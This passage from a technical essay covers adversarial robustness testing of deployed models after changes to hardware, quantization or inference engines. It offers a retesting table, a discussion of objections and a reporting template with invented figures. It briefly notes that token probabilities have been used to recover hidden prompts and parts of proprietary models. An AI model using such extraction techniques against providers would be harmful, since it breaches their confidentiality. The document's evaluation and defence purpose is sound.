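The postmortem shows that a change in traffic, a compiler or an old workaround can alter what users receive while the weights stay the same. It does not mention any attacks or measure whether the faults made the models easier to fool. A sensible rule is to scale retesting to the size of the change.

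| Change | Response |
|---|---|
| Outputs stay identical, bit for bit, on a large test set at every batch size in use | Keep the old result |
| New GPU, kernel, library or compiler, with the same number formats | Compare scores and repeat the saved attacks; compute new ones if labels change or the scores shift by as much as typical margins |
| New number format, quantization settings, pruning, cache compression or approximate circuit | Compute new attacks |
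| Looser checks in speculative decoding, or new rules for choosing tokens | Compute new attacks |

A tester can use saved attacks to show that an update has made a system worse, but not that the system is safe. The tester computed these attacks on the old implementation and is only replaying them on the new one. If they stop working after the update, the tester needs to attack the new version directly.

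### Objections

The full procedure takes a lot of computation, especially for a large language model or a chip that exists only in simulation. Much of that computation is avoidable, since quick attacks settle many inputs and bit-for-bit comparisons make some retests unnecessary. A company that still lacks the resources for direct attacks can publish its replay results, provided it describes them as a measure of transfer and not as robust accuracy.

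Disclosing the implementation can help attackers, especially if it is a proprietary circuit inside a hosted service, and some operators will object for that reason. Token probabilities also help both attackers and auditors. According to Chauvin and colleagues, researchers have used them to recover hidden prompts and parts of proprietary models. However, an operator can give the design and the probabilities to an evaluator in confidence and publish only the results. *IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes a way to audit a provider's computations with cryptographic-style proofs while keeping the model's weights and internal values secret. Such proofs could show that the provider ran the model it claimed to, but somebody would still have to attack that model to test its robustness.

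A large service may also have too many configurations to test. Anthropic, for example, uses three kinds of hardware, and variations in engine, number format and batch size add many more configurations. If several configurations give identical outputs, testing one of them is enough. For the rest, testers can start with those that handle the most traffic and those with the coarsest arithmetic, and limit their claims to the configurations they tested.

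If attackers can choose where to send their requests, an evaluation should report the robust accuracy of the weakest configuration they can reach, rather than an average weighted by traffic. They could pick the weakest route, or keep trying until they reach a weak server. In the Anthropic incident, a user whose request went to the wrong kind of server was likely to get the same server for follow-up requests.

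Engine developers could do some of the testing. Kadadekar notes that their documentation covers speed but not whether an optimisation changes a model's behaviour, and suggests that they publish results from a standard comparison. These results would help users choose an engine, but someone would still have to test the finished system by attacking it.

### A reporting template

The entries below continue the invented example.

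| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Robust accuracy of the chip is at most 44% (95% interval 41% to 47%) |
| Function tested | The chip itself, not an emulator |
| Implementation | Chip model and revision; engine version; 8-bit weights and activations; approximate multiplier in all convolutions; batch size 1; no randomness |
| Attacker | Knows the weights and the circuit; unlimited queries; L∞ budget 0.03 |
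| Test data | 1,000 images, chosen at random before any attack |
| Accuracy without attack | f 80%, r 80% |
| Attack on f | 50% tested on f, 70% tested on r |
| Attack on r | 66% tested on f, 48% tested on r |
| Worst result per image | f 46%, r 44% |
| Attacks used | Names, steps, restarts and step sizes, with a link to the code |
| Sanity checks | Result of each check, including any that failed |
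| Valid until | Any change to the number formats, circuit, engine or preprocessing |
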